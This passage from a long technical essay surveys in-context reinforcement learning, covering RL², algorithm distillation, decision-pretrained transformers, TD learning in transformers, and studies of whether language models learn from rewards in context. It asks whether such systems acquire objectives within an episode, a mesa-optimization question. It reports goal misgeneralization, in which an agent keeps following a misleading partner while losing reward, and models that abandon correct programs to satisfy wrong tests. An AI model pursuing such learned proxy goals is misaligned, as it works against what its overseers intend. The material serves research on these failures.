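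The extra-steps result is weaker evidence against memory than the retraining. Any memory whose reader has adjusted to one step of writing could become harder to use after five. The dot-product loss is also a poor measure of recall. In the one-number example it equals −3S, which goes on falling as S grows past 3, so a lower loss doesn't mean that the memory returns something closer to the stored value. (LaCT rescales its fast weights after each update, which stops them from growing without limit.)

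The study is also limited to losses that bind keys to values. It leaves out test-time training methods in which the inner loop reduces the model's final task loss, such as next-token prediction error. The theorem requires the last layer to be linear. Both designs in the ascent experiments use dot-product losses, so the results don't show what would happen in Gated DeltaNet or KDA, which reduce a squared error.

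### Does the sign matter for squared error?

In a paper that is partly a reply, Hu proves that for dot-product losses, under stated conditions, ascent in one model produces the same outputs as descent in another model with some signs reversed. Equal scores after retraining therefore can't show that the layer doesn't work as a memory, because one would expect them either way.

Squared error has no such symmetry, because its gradient contains the memory's current prediction. With a target of 3 and a β of 0.5, ascent moves the stored value from 0 to −1.5 and then to −3.75. The error grows by half at each step, and changing a sign elsewhere won't fix that. Hu trained a small squared-error model both ways on a task with eight classes and a dozen labeled examples per context. It reached 79.47% accuracy with descent and 70.38% with ascent. The direction matters here, but even with ascent the model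 had learned to use a memory that moves away from its targets, since guessing would give only 12.5%.

Hu also intervened on released language models with squared-error test-time training layers. On about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, the model with 760 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.77. Reversing the inner gradient raised perplexity to 2,595.69, and freezing the fast weights raised it to 54.18. Removing the memory's prediction from the update raised it only to 13.15, although that prediction is roughly what makes the update correct the memory instead of just adding to it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. These results don't conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, because Hu tested finished models without retraining them.

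These language models therefore depend heavily on writing to their memories. On this text, they depend much less on the error correction that makes the update look like learning. This is partly because the layers normalize the prediction before comparing it with its target, which almost exactly cancels the prediction's contribution at the initial settings. Training partly restored that contribution, to about a quarter of the gradient's size. Hu warns against concluding that error correction is unimportant, because the novel doesn't test whether a model can replace an outdated fact, and the rest of the update still depends on the memory's current state.

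An inner loss can also track performance closely. In *GradMem* (2026), the inner loop adjusts a few memory tokens so that the whole model can reconstruct the context from them. Retrieving stored pairs, the test task, is nearly the same problem, and extra inner steps helped. With enough steps, GradMem did better overall than LaCT while storing about 1,000 numbers, compared with LaCT's 49,000.

How much we can learn about a model from its inner loss thus depends on how the rest of the model uses the result. The linear-attention construction arguably failed the 2019 requirement that an optimizer's objective be explicitly represented. A test-time training layer comes much closer to meeting it, because its designers write the loss down and can replace it with another. But when Liu and colleagues in effect replaced the loss with its negative and retrained the language model, it predicted text about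 as well as before. Treating the inner loss as that model's objective would have led to the mistaken conclusion that the model was trying to misremember its context.

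## Networks trained to do reinforcement learning in context

Every inner loss so far measures fit to the past, such as how well a slope fits some examples or how accurately a memory returns what it stored. A goal concerns what happens next, and the work on in-context learning that comes closest to goals is about reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behavior to collect more reward over time. The learner's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

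Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a network's policy by changing its weights, which takes a lot of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, pointed out that a network needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master an Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. They and others therefore trained networks to do in-context reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward after their weights are frozen. Such a network reads its own past actions and rewards and chooses better actions as the record grows.

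### A bandit with two arms

The simplest problem of this kind is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The player has several arms to pull, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and tries to win as much as possible in a fixed number of pulls. The player has to use some pulls for exploration (trying arms to find out what they pay) and can use the rest for exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best). Regret is the reward the player loses by not pulling the best arm every time.

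Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, decides between the two by chance. Suppose that at the start every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Arm A then wins 3 of 4 pulls and arm B wins 1 of 2. The plausibility of each payout probability p is now proportional to p³(1 − p) for A and to p(1 − p) for B. Thompson sampling draws one value of p at random for each arm, according to these plausibilities, and pulls the arm with the higher draw. The chance that this is A is

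∫ 20 p³(1 − p) (3p² − 2p³) dp = 5/7

with p running from 0 to 1. The part before the second bracket is the probability density of A's draw, and the second bracket is the chance that B's draw is lower. The method therefore pulls A about 71% of the time and keeps exploring B with the rest. If wins and losses trade places, so that A has won 1 of 4 and B still 1 of 2, the chance of pulling A drops to 2/7.

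The player mostly chooses A in one case and B in the other, although the rule is the same in both. If a network's weights contain the rule and its context contains the record, changing the context can reverse which arm the network chooses. The network seeks reward in both cases because that behavior comes from the weights.

### Training a network to explore

The network in *RL²* is recurrent, so it reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step it receives the current state of the environment, its last action, and the reward for that action. An outer reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights. It draws a task at random, lets the network make several attempts at it, and adds up the reward from all of them. It then clears the hidden state and draws another task. The network is not told which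 task it has, so it can score well only by identifying the task early and acting on that information. Duan and colleagues call each attempt an episode, but the whole series is an episode in the sense defined earlier, because the hidden state carries over between attempts.

They trained the network on random bandits and tested it on 1,000 new ones for each setting. The table compares its average total reward, counting 1 per win, with that of Thompson sampling and of the Gittins index, a classical method that balances exploration and exploitation as well as possible in an endless game where later rewards count for less.

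| Bandit | Random pulls | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did as well as the hand-designed methods on the shorter problems but fell behind the Gittins index on the longest ones. The outer training seems to have caused that gap. When Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to copy the Gittins index's choices, it did as well as the index.

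The approach was also tested in random mazes, which the network saw only through images, with a target in an unknown place. In small mazes, the average successful route took 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so the network was using what it had learned on the first. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. It had been trained with only two attempts per maze, and it did not improve further when given a third, fourth and fifth.

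Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, presented nearly the same method in the same month. Their basic network had 48 recurrent units and trained on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. With its weights frozen, it had less regret on new bandits than Thompson sampling, though more than the Gittins index. Without the reward among its inputs, it performed at chance.

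One of their experiments tested whether a network would give up reward for information. It used a bandit with 11 arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the best. A first pull yields 1.4 on average from one of the first ten arms and 0.55 from the eleventh. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Someone who saw only the first pull might conclude that the network was avoiding reward.

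Another experiment adapted a 1949 study of monkeys by Harry Harlow. In each episode, the network repeatedly saw the same two unfamiliar photographs, in changing positions. Turning toward one of them earned a reward of 1, and turning toward the other earned a reward of -1. The successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose the rewarded photograph every time after that. With the better of two architectures and the best settings, 43% of training runs produced such a network. The test photographs had never appeared in training, so nothing in the weights could have favored one of them. The network acquired its target during the episode, from the outcome of its first choice.

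Such a target does not necessarily persist after the reward for it ends. In another experiment, the payout probabilities changed during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network followed the changes, and a model fitted to its choices had a higher learning rate when the probabilities changed quickly. The network's only information about the speed of change was its own record of rewards.

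Wang and colleagues describe the result as a second reinforcement learning algorithm, separate from the one that trained the weights. Alignment researchers have since argued on forums about whether it is evidence for mesa-optimization. The second algorithm contains assumptions from the tasks it was trained on. Some networks were trained only on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a loss on one arm suggested that the other was more likely to pay out. These networks did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent.

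In 2018, Wang and others proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. Slow learning from reward sets up a network, and activity in that network does the fast learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites an experiment that supports this idea. In a task where the rewarded option switched, learning across sessions relied on changes to synapses in one part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on ongoing activity there.

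### Reward-seeking from imitation

The outer training in both studies rewarded the network for collecting reward, so its reward-seeking is not very surprising. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, got a similar result by imitation alone. They let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn thousands of tasks separately and saved the complete record of each run, from the first unskilled attempts to the last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records, with a context long enough to span several attempts. The recorded learner keeps improving, so to predict its actions well, the transformer must also predict the improvement.

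In one test, called Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid. It observes its own coordinates and receives a reward of 1 for finding an unmarked goal square. In a harder test, a key and a door are hidden in the same grid, so there are 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in the training records. The transformer began each new task with an empty context and explored. Over many attempts it improved until it was close to optimal, with no change to its weights. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned to imitate.

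Two comparisons show that this ability came from training on records of improvement across attempts. A transformer trained only on records of experts, which contained no learning, failed to explore in most of the tests. A transformer trained on records of learning could learn a task nearly perfectly only when its context held two to four whole attempts, because a shorter context shows no improvement from one attempt to the next.

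Laskin and colleagues also filled the context with attempts by a partly trained agent before handing over control to the transformer. The transformer trained on experts continued the level of skill in the context, performing about as well as that agent had. The one trained on learning histories continued a pattern of improvement, getting better until it was nearly optimal.

Evidence in the context could also override a bias from training. In a bandit with ten arms, the odd-numbered arms gave higher rewards in 95% of the training tasks, and the even-numbered arms did in 95% of the test tasks. On the test tasks, the transformer did better than RL² and nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, which has no such bias.

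The transformer was trained only to predict actions. Rewards appeared in its input but not in its training loss. It learned to pursue reward from records of the learner pursuing reward.

### Exploration without being trained to explore

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on a more direct problem, predicting the best action in a task from a record of actions and rewards. They generated the training tasks themselves, so they could supply the correct answers. They called the trained model a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT).

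This training does not explicitly reward exploration, but the two-armed bandit shows how exploration can arise. Suppose the payout probabilities in the training tasks are uniformly distributed. Among tasks where A has won 3 of 4 pulls and B has won 1 of 2, A is the better arm in 5/7. A network that predicts the better arm as well as possible must therefore give A a probability of 5/7. If it then samples its action from this prediction, it is doing Thompson sampling.

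Lee and colleagues proved a general version of this. With a small change to the training, a DPT that fits its training distribution perfectly behaves exactly like posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many states. In experiments with five-armed bandits, a trained DPT had about as little regret as Thompson sampling and another standard method. They also tested it on a 10 by 10 version of Dark Room, with goal squares that were not in the training data. When its context held a record of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1, the DPT earned 61.5. If the record included reaching the goal, the DPT went straight there.

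The DPT could also outperform the algorithm that generated its training data. In one set of bandits, the payouts of different arms depended on a few shared numbers. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated each arm separately. The DPT learned to use the connection between the arms and had much lower regret than that algorithm. One limitation is that training requires correct answers, though answers from another trained agent worked almost as well.

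### Good performance without exact Bayesian inference

The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so it doesn't show what real networks do. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough to calculate the ideal solution. The ideal, or Bayes-optimal, agent earns the highest expected reward possible given how the tasks are drawn. This is a higher standard than Thompson sampling because the agent explores exactly as much as the information is worth. After training, the networks' performance was almost indistinguishable from the ideal.

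Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal states of the two kinds of agent. In a bandit with wins and losses, the ideal agent has to remember only the number of wins and losses for each arm. They trained another network to translate the recurrent network's hidden state into the ideal agent's memory. This worked well, and the translated memory led to nearly the same outputs. Translating in the opposite direction was less accurate, which they attribute to the recurrent networks remembering more than they need. For example, an ideal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a trained network may be in two different states.

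In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues turned this kind of observation into statistical tests for the DPT in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet. Both are easy to see in the two-armed bandit.

One condition is that only the relevant totals matter, here each arm's wins and losses. If arm A has won three of four pulls and arm B has won one of two, the chance of choosing A must be 5/7, regardless of the order of the results. The other condition, known as the martingale property, is that the chance of choosing each arm must stay the same on average across the future results the sampler predicts. In this example, the predicted chance that B's next pull wins is one half. A win would lower the chance of choosing A to 25/42 (about 60%), and a loss would raise it to 5/6 (about 83%). The average of the two is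 still 5/7.

Chen and colleagues took the records of 5,000 random bandits and either sorted each by reward or changed the individual rewards while keeping the totals the same. The DPT's choices shifted systematically in every test. The researchers could not test the original DPT for the martingale property because it does not predict rewards, so they built two variants that do. Both variants failed every test of the first condition. One also failed every martingale test, and the other failed all but two.

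These failures may be small, because a test with 5,000 samples can produce an extremely low p-value even when the deviation is tiny. In bandits with bell-shaped noise, the regret of one variant closely followed that of Thompson sampling even though its action probabilities differed. A network redesigned so that order could not affect it still failed the other tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main problem.

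Good average reward is therefore weak evidence about how a trained network chooses its actions. Unusual contexts contribute little to the average, so a network with near-perfect scores may still not take the action the Bayesian formula predicts after a strange run of results.

### Temporal-difference learning inside a transformer

For one part of reinforcement learning, researchers do know a calculation that a transformer can run and that training can produce. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total future reward to expect from it under a fixed policy, with later rewards counting for less. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that describes state s, and let the estimated value be w·φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward R,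 temporal-difference learning updates w by

w ← w + α (R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)) φ(s)

where α is a step size and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The bracket compares the old estimate for s with a better-informed one, the reward that actually came plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

For example, a single state with φ = 1 might always lead back to itself and give a reward of 1 each time. With γ = ½, its true value is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the step size is 1 and w starts at 0, the bracket is 1, so w becomes 1. The bracket is then 1 + ½ − 1 = ½, so w becomes 1.5, then 1.75, and so on toward 2.

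In the transformer, each token holds φ(s), γφ(s′) and R. Each layer of linear attention performs one such update, averaged over the whole context, and replaces R in every token with the current value of the bracket. In the example, the reward entry goes from 1 to ½ to ¼. The proof for regression works the same way, with each layer subtracting the latest step's change to the predictions from the labels. But temporal-difference learning is not gradient descent, because its target depends on w and the update ignores that dependence.

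The researchers then trained transformers on many random tasks of this kind, only to estimate values accurately. The weights converged to a form that performs temporal-difference learning, although the same architecture could have implemented other methods. The researchers can partly explain this for a single layer. They proved that once training reaches a certain set of weights that implements the method, it does not leave, but they did not prove that training must reach it.

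This transformer estimates values but does not choose actions, so it is only part of an agent. Still, it makes the division between weights and context unusually clear. The weights determine which entry of a token counts as the reward, and the context supplies the number in that entry. If the state in the example gave a reward of −1 each time, the estimate would approach −2. But no sequence of states and rewards could make this network estimate the future total of a different entry.

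### An agent that follows a misleading partner

An agent that receives reward as an input will not necessarily be guided by it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world of obstacles and colored spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in an order drawn at random for each episode. It earns reward for each correct visit, loses reward for each incorrect one, and receives its past reward as an input. In training, the world sometimes contained a partner that knew the correct order and disappeared at some point during the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

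In the test, the partner stayed throughout but visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent kept following it and losing reward, even though a few penalties would have been enough to show that something was wrong. It finished far below the 0 or 1 that acting at random or doing nothing would usually have earned. The agent still found its way around the obstacles, so lack of skill was not the problem.

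*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) had already reported that the agent follows an incorrect demonstration and keeps repeating the incorrect path after the demonstrator has left. The researchers who built the agent had not determined whether it remembers a path through space or the order of the spheres.

The agent learned the bad route during the episode from what it observed, and the route guided its later actions even when the partner was gone. This is closer to an objective acquired within an episode than the photograph or the goal square, because the agent kept to the route while it was losing reward. However, the tendency to copy a partner came from training, where copying had always earned reward and had looked the same as learning to visit the right spheres. Shah and colleagues say that the training reward was correct throughout and that the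 agent had learned to follow its partner instead.

Training probably also explains why the penalties had so little effect. An expert partner never led the agent to a wrong sphere, so the agent had little chance to learn to abandon a partner when the reward turns negative. The proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, including bad ones, so that the agent learns when to stop following.

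## Whether language models learn from reward in context

RL² and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned from reward in context because researchers had trained them on many tasks that involved reward. A language model is first trained to predict text, but an agent built on one constantly reads things that could serve as rewards, such as scores, test results and error messages. Two studies tested whether scores in the context steer a model's later attempts and reached opposite conclusions.

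### Attempts and scores in the prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, used a deliberately simple procedure. The model attempts a task, and its answer gets a number labeled "Reward". The model then tries again with a prompt that contains the task, the earlier attempts with their numbers, and an instruction. The instruction is either to answer completely differently from before or to use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. In one version the two instructions alternate, and in another the model picks one each time.

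One task was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the game and supplied the rewards, using a separate prompt to rate each step by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. Another task was ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that awards up to 100 points for completing subgoals. In a third, GPT-4.1 mini used only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version.

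The table compares the version with alternating instructions to three other methods. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best one. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own answers in words, and in Reflexion, it writes a reflection after each attempt.

| Method | Game of 24, solved at least once | ScienceWorld, average best score | Abstracts, ROUGE-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with scores | 90% | 88 | 0.59 |
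| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 | 0.44 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 | 0.45 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 | 0.46 |

The results on abstracts are the most persuasive. The model could not have memorized the abstracts, so it could learn which wording was right only from the scores. However, recall doesn't penalize extra text, so part of the gain may have come from writing longer abstracts. The advantage was also smaller on other tasks. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 47% with this method and 43% with Self-Refine. With its reasoning mode on, it solved 80% with this method and 83% with Self-Refine.

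Song and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Performance dropped when they set every reward to zero, when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt, and when they left out the rewards and always asked for something different. Always asking for a higher reward worked about as well as the full method.

To test whether reward affects attention inside Qwen3-32B, they also labeled its earlier answers with a 1 or a 10 at random. In 597 of the 2,048 attention heads they examined, attention to an answer depended on its label, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Some of these heads attended more to high-reward answers, and a slightly larger number attended more to low-reward ones. The labels therefore affect the model's attention, but this doesn't show that the model improves because of them.

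### The same attempts with false scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, kept the model's earlier attempts in the prompt and varied the scores shown with them. In their main experiment, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 repeatedly attempted 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks, ScienceWorld, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The last two contain short programming problems, scored by the share of tests that the program passes. Some runs showed the true scores. Others showed random scores, no scores, or flipped scores that made the best attempts look like the worst.

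With true scores, the model did clearly better than with no memory of its attempts, as in Song and colleagues' experiments. But it improved almost as much with random scores or none. Even with flipped scores, from which a reinforcement learner would learn to fail, it did much better than without memory, although it did slightly worse than with true scores on the programming problems.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of true scores over no scores ran from −5.6 to +13.0 percentage points.

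A second experiment gave six models the same five attempts in every condition. Three were open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and three were small or mid-range commercial models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). In 213 of the 360 problem-model pairs, the model did no better than it did without memory. In another 133, it improved but did at least as well with random or flipped scores as with the true ones. The model improved and did best with the true scores in only 14 pairs.

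That last number probably exaggerates how little the scores matter, because ties count as evidence against an effect of reward, and many results seem to have been ties. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, the true scores should still have come first by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved. They came first in under a tenth. The ties may have occurred because the model solved the problem in every condition.

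### Copying earlier attempts

If the scores contribute so little, the attempts themselves must help, and Kwon and colleagues found that the model often copies them. They measured how often Qwen3.5 9B wrote a program with the same structure as one of ten attempts at the same problem. The rate was 16.3% when the model hadn't seen the attempts and 34.3% when the prompt included them without scores. It was still about 27% when every attempt was labeled a failure, and about 30% with an instruction not to imitate the failures.

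To compare the two influences, they measured how much the presence of an attempt in the prompt raises the model's probability of writing it again:

Δ = log p(attempt, when the prompt includes it) − log p(attempt, when it does not)

averaged over the tokens in the attempt. For the lowest-scoring attempt, shown without a score, Δ was 0.416, so each token became about 50% more likely on average. Adding a score, true or flipped, changed this by at most 0.058, about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

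The reward looks more important in the table, which shows how often the model reproduced the worst and the best of the ten attempts.

| Contents of the prompt | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, but with this attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with this attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |
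| True scores, and the model writes a short thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Showing the best attempt without a score raised the rate by 0.7 points, and adding its true score raised it by another 1.2. Every change in the score moved the rates in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. Position has a much larger effect, but that effect is also concentrated on the best attempt, so the model somehow distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The last row suggests that it distinguishes them better when it can reason before answering. These rates are low, and the paper's appendix gives somewhat different values for a few of them, so small differences may be noise.

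Kwon and colleagues conclude that the process is ordinary in-context learning with a reward field added, and they compare it to the finding that random labels in few-shot prompts barely hurt performance. The results with damaged attempts fit this comparison. On MBPP+, the model scored about 0.24 whether its earlier programs were intact, had their lines reordered or contained a random token that stopped them from running. Replacing these programs with attempts at a different problem halved the score.

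### How far the two studies conflict

In all of these studies, models improve when they can see their earlier attempts. The findings differ on whether seeing the rewards for those attempts also helps, and Song and colleagues' evidence that it does is weaker than it first appears. Their version without rewards also changed the instructions, which always asked for something different from the earlier attempts. Setting every reward to zero isn't neutral either, because it marks every attempt as a failure. They used false rewards only to study attention, so they didn't test whether false rewards would have worked as well as true ones.

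Kwon and colleagues chose tasks in which the score adds little information. A model can often judge a short program by reading it, and ScienceWorld reports in words what each action did. Their ScienceWorld prompt also required a single action with no explanation, which left the model no room to reason about the scores. When they replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the words did hurt performance. They also did not test very large models, while Song and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4.1.

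Both sets of results would make sense if a model uses rewards mainly when they contain information it can't get another way. Unseen abstracts are such a case, so random scores should hurt performance substantially there, but neither study tested random scores on unseen abstracts.

### Bandits, where only the reward is informative

A bandit problem is a cleaner test if the names of the arms are meaningless. The model then has only past rewards to guide its choices, and copying earlier choices is a bad strategy until it has tried the other arms.

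Early language models were poor at learning from reward in context. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly on a five-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 often settled on an inferior arm. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs, it chose the best arm only a handful of times. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each arm's average reward in place of the raw history.

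Newer models do much better under favorable conditions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) adapted that successful prompt for Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Their bandit had three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. The arms were named either with random strings or with the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In some runs these labels matched the payouts, and in others "Highest" and "Lowest" were swapped. The table gives the regret in noise-free rewards, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

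| Model | Random names | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

When the arms had meaningless names, two of the three models matched the regret of 0.15 that a standard bandit algorithm had while ignoring names, so reward clearly guided their choices. With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the arm called "Highest", which gave the least reward. When Austin and colleagues presented the problem as recommending clothes, OLMo's regret with swapped labels was 1.00, meaning it chose the worst arm every time.

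This is partly a failure to explore. A model that pulls "Highest", receives 25 points and never tries another arm has no evidence that 25 is low. Its expectation about what the labels mean comes from its weights, and the reward does not contradict that expectation strongly enough to make the model try other arms.

The weights also affect how the models interpret reward. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stayed the same, but the models explored much more and relied less on the labels. The researchers attribute this to conventions in the training text, where positive rewards usually mean success and negative ones mean failure. On this account, the models had learned in training which rewards are good enough to stop exploring. However, each setting had only ten runs, and the models were mid-sized.

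### An error signal inside Llama

A model's choices in a bandit task show that reward matters, but not how the model processes it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama 3 70B for the temporal-difference error, which the value-estimating transformers also computed in each layer. This error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the old estimate. Suppose a learner estimates that going left is worth 4. It goes left, receives no reward, and reaches a state where the best action is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. Going left was better than expected, so the learner raises its estimate.

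In the main task, Llama chose left or right to reach an "apple" or an "orange" state, with no reward, and then chose again to receive a reward that depended on both choices. Over 30 rounds, the first seven of which used random actions, the larger Llama often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A model of a reinforcement learner that plans for later reward described the larger Llama's choices better than one that considers only the immediate reward. A model that repeats earlier choices predicted them worse than chance, so copying does not explain these choices.

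The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, which are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. One feature, a little under halfway through the model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. This would be modest evidence by itself, because the correlation accounts for about a third of the variation and the feature was the best match among many.

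The interventions are stronger evidence. Setting this feature to zero made Llama worse at the task and made its choices less like a reinforcement learner's. Removing the feature least correlated with the error in the same layer did not make Llama's choices less like a reinforcement learner's. When the researchers held the original feature at a strongly negative value, later layers tracked both the errors and the estimated values less closely.

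In a second task, Llama read the moves of a reinforcement learner in a small grid and had to predict the next one. It predicted the same moves better when shown the true rewards than when shown random ones. A similar change to the rewards made almost no difference in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, but here the rewards helped to explain why the moves were changing.

Demircan and colleagues also found a similar error signal in a task without reward. Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Some of its features tracked the error that temporal-difference learning would use to predict which points come up later. Removing the feature that best matched this error lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The mechanism may therefore be a general way of predicting what comes later, which Llama also applies to reward when prompted to maximize it.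 The study covers one model on simple tasks and does not trace the circuit that computes the error.

### Training agents to learn across attempts

A language model that makes little use of reward after ordinary training could learn to use it better. *RL²* rewards an agent for a whole series of attempts at each task, and developers can apply this approach to language-model agents too.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, did this with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle from the same starting position, and after each failure it writes a reflection that it can read during the next attempt. During training, actions in attempt n receive credit for the reward in that attempt, g(n), and for later rewards:

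G(n) = g(n) + 0.6 g(n+1) + 0.36 g(n+2)

If the agent fails its first attempt and earns a reward of 1 on its second, the first attempt still receives a credit of 0.6, ignoring the discount within an attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the first attempt no credit, even if it produced the information that made success possible.

The table compares this training with the best ordinary method in the study. It shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and within three attempts in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop.

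| Task | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | Linked attempts, 1 attempt | Linked attempts, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In two of the three tasks, the agent trained on linked attempts did worse at first and much better later, as expected if it used its first attempt partly to explore. The improvement came from the training, since reflections alone did little for the original model, which solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with reflections and 12.9% without them. The trained agent also did better on types of household task it had not trained on. For example, it completed 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% after ordinary training.

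The form of the memory also mattered. Agents that trained with only their reflections solved 56.4% of the Sokoban puzzles, while those that had only the raw record of their attempts solved 34.8%. One possible reason is that seeing raw attempts encourages copying. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, their model reproduced old programs only about 12% of the time, less often than with no memory at all.

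Written lessons can also serve as instructions. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), a second model reads the record between attempts and writes new guidance, which becomes the agent's entire system prompt. Nothing else carries over to the next attempt. If the guidance misstated what the task requires, the agent would receive the error as an instruction and have no earlier record to check it against.

Other studies have widened the range of tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The models made three attempts with the whole history in context, and the reward was the number of successes. The study then tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which were not part of this training. The 14-billion-parameter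 version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and larger models gained more from the training than smaller ones. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the last attempt, so the agent can use earlier ones to explore. The method targets settings with several agents.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to repair programs after seeing earlier attempts and a failed test. The models trained on at most three rounds of repair but kept improving when given more. *COBALT* also found that language models sometimes abandon a correct program to satisfy an incorrect test, so learning to follow feedback can do harm when the feedback is wrong.

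Training can therefore produce agents that learn from trial and error in context, even on unfamiliar games. But higher success on later attempts does not show how much they use the reward itself, because they also have other information. In Mastermind, the agent sees how close each guess was, and in Minesweeper, an agent that retries the same board can do better by remembering where the mines are. In both games, the agent learns during the episode how to succeed, but the prompt and earlier training determine what counts as success.

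## What would count as an objective learned within one context

To acquire an objective during an episode, an agent would have to treat something different as success at a later step than at the first. This change is hard to recognize, partly because people use "objective" for several things that can be present in one run.

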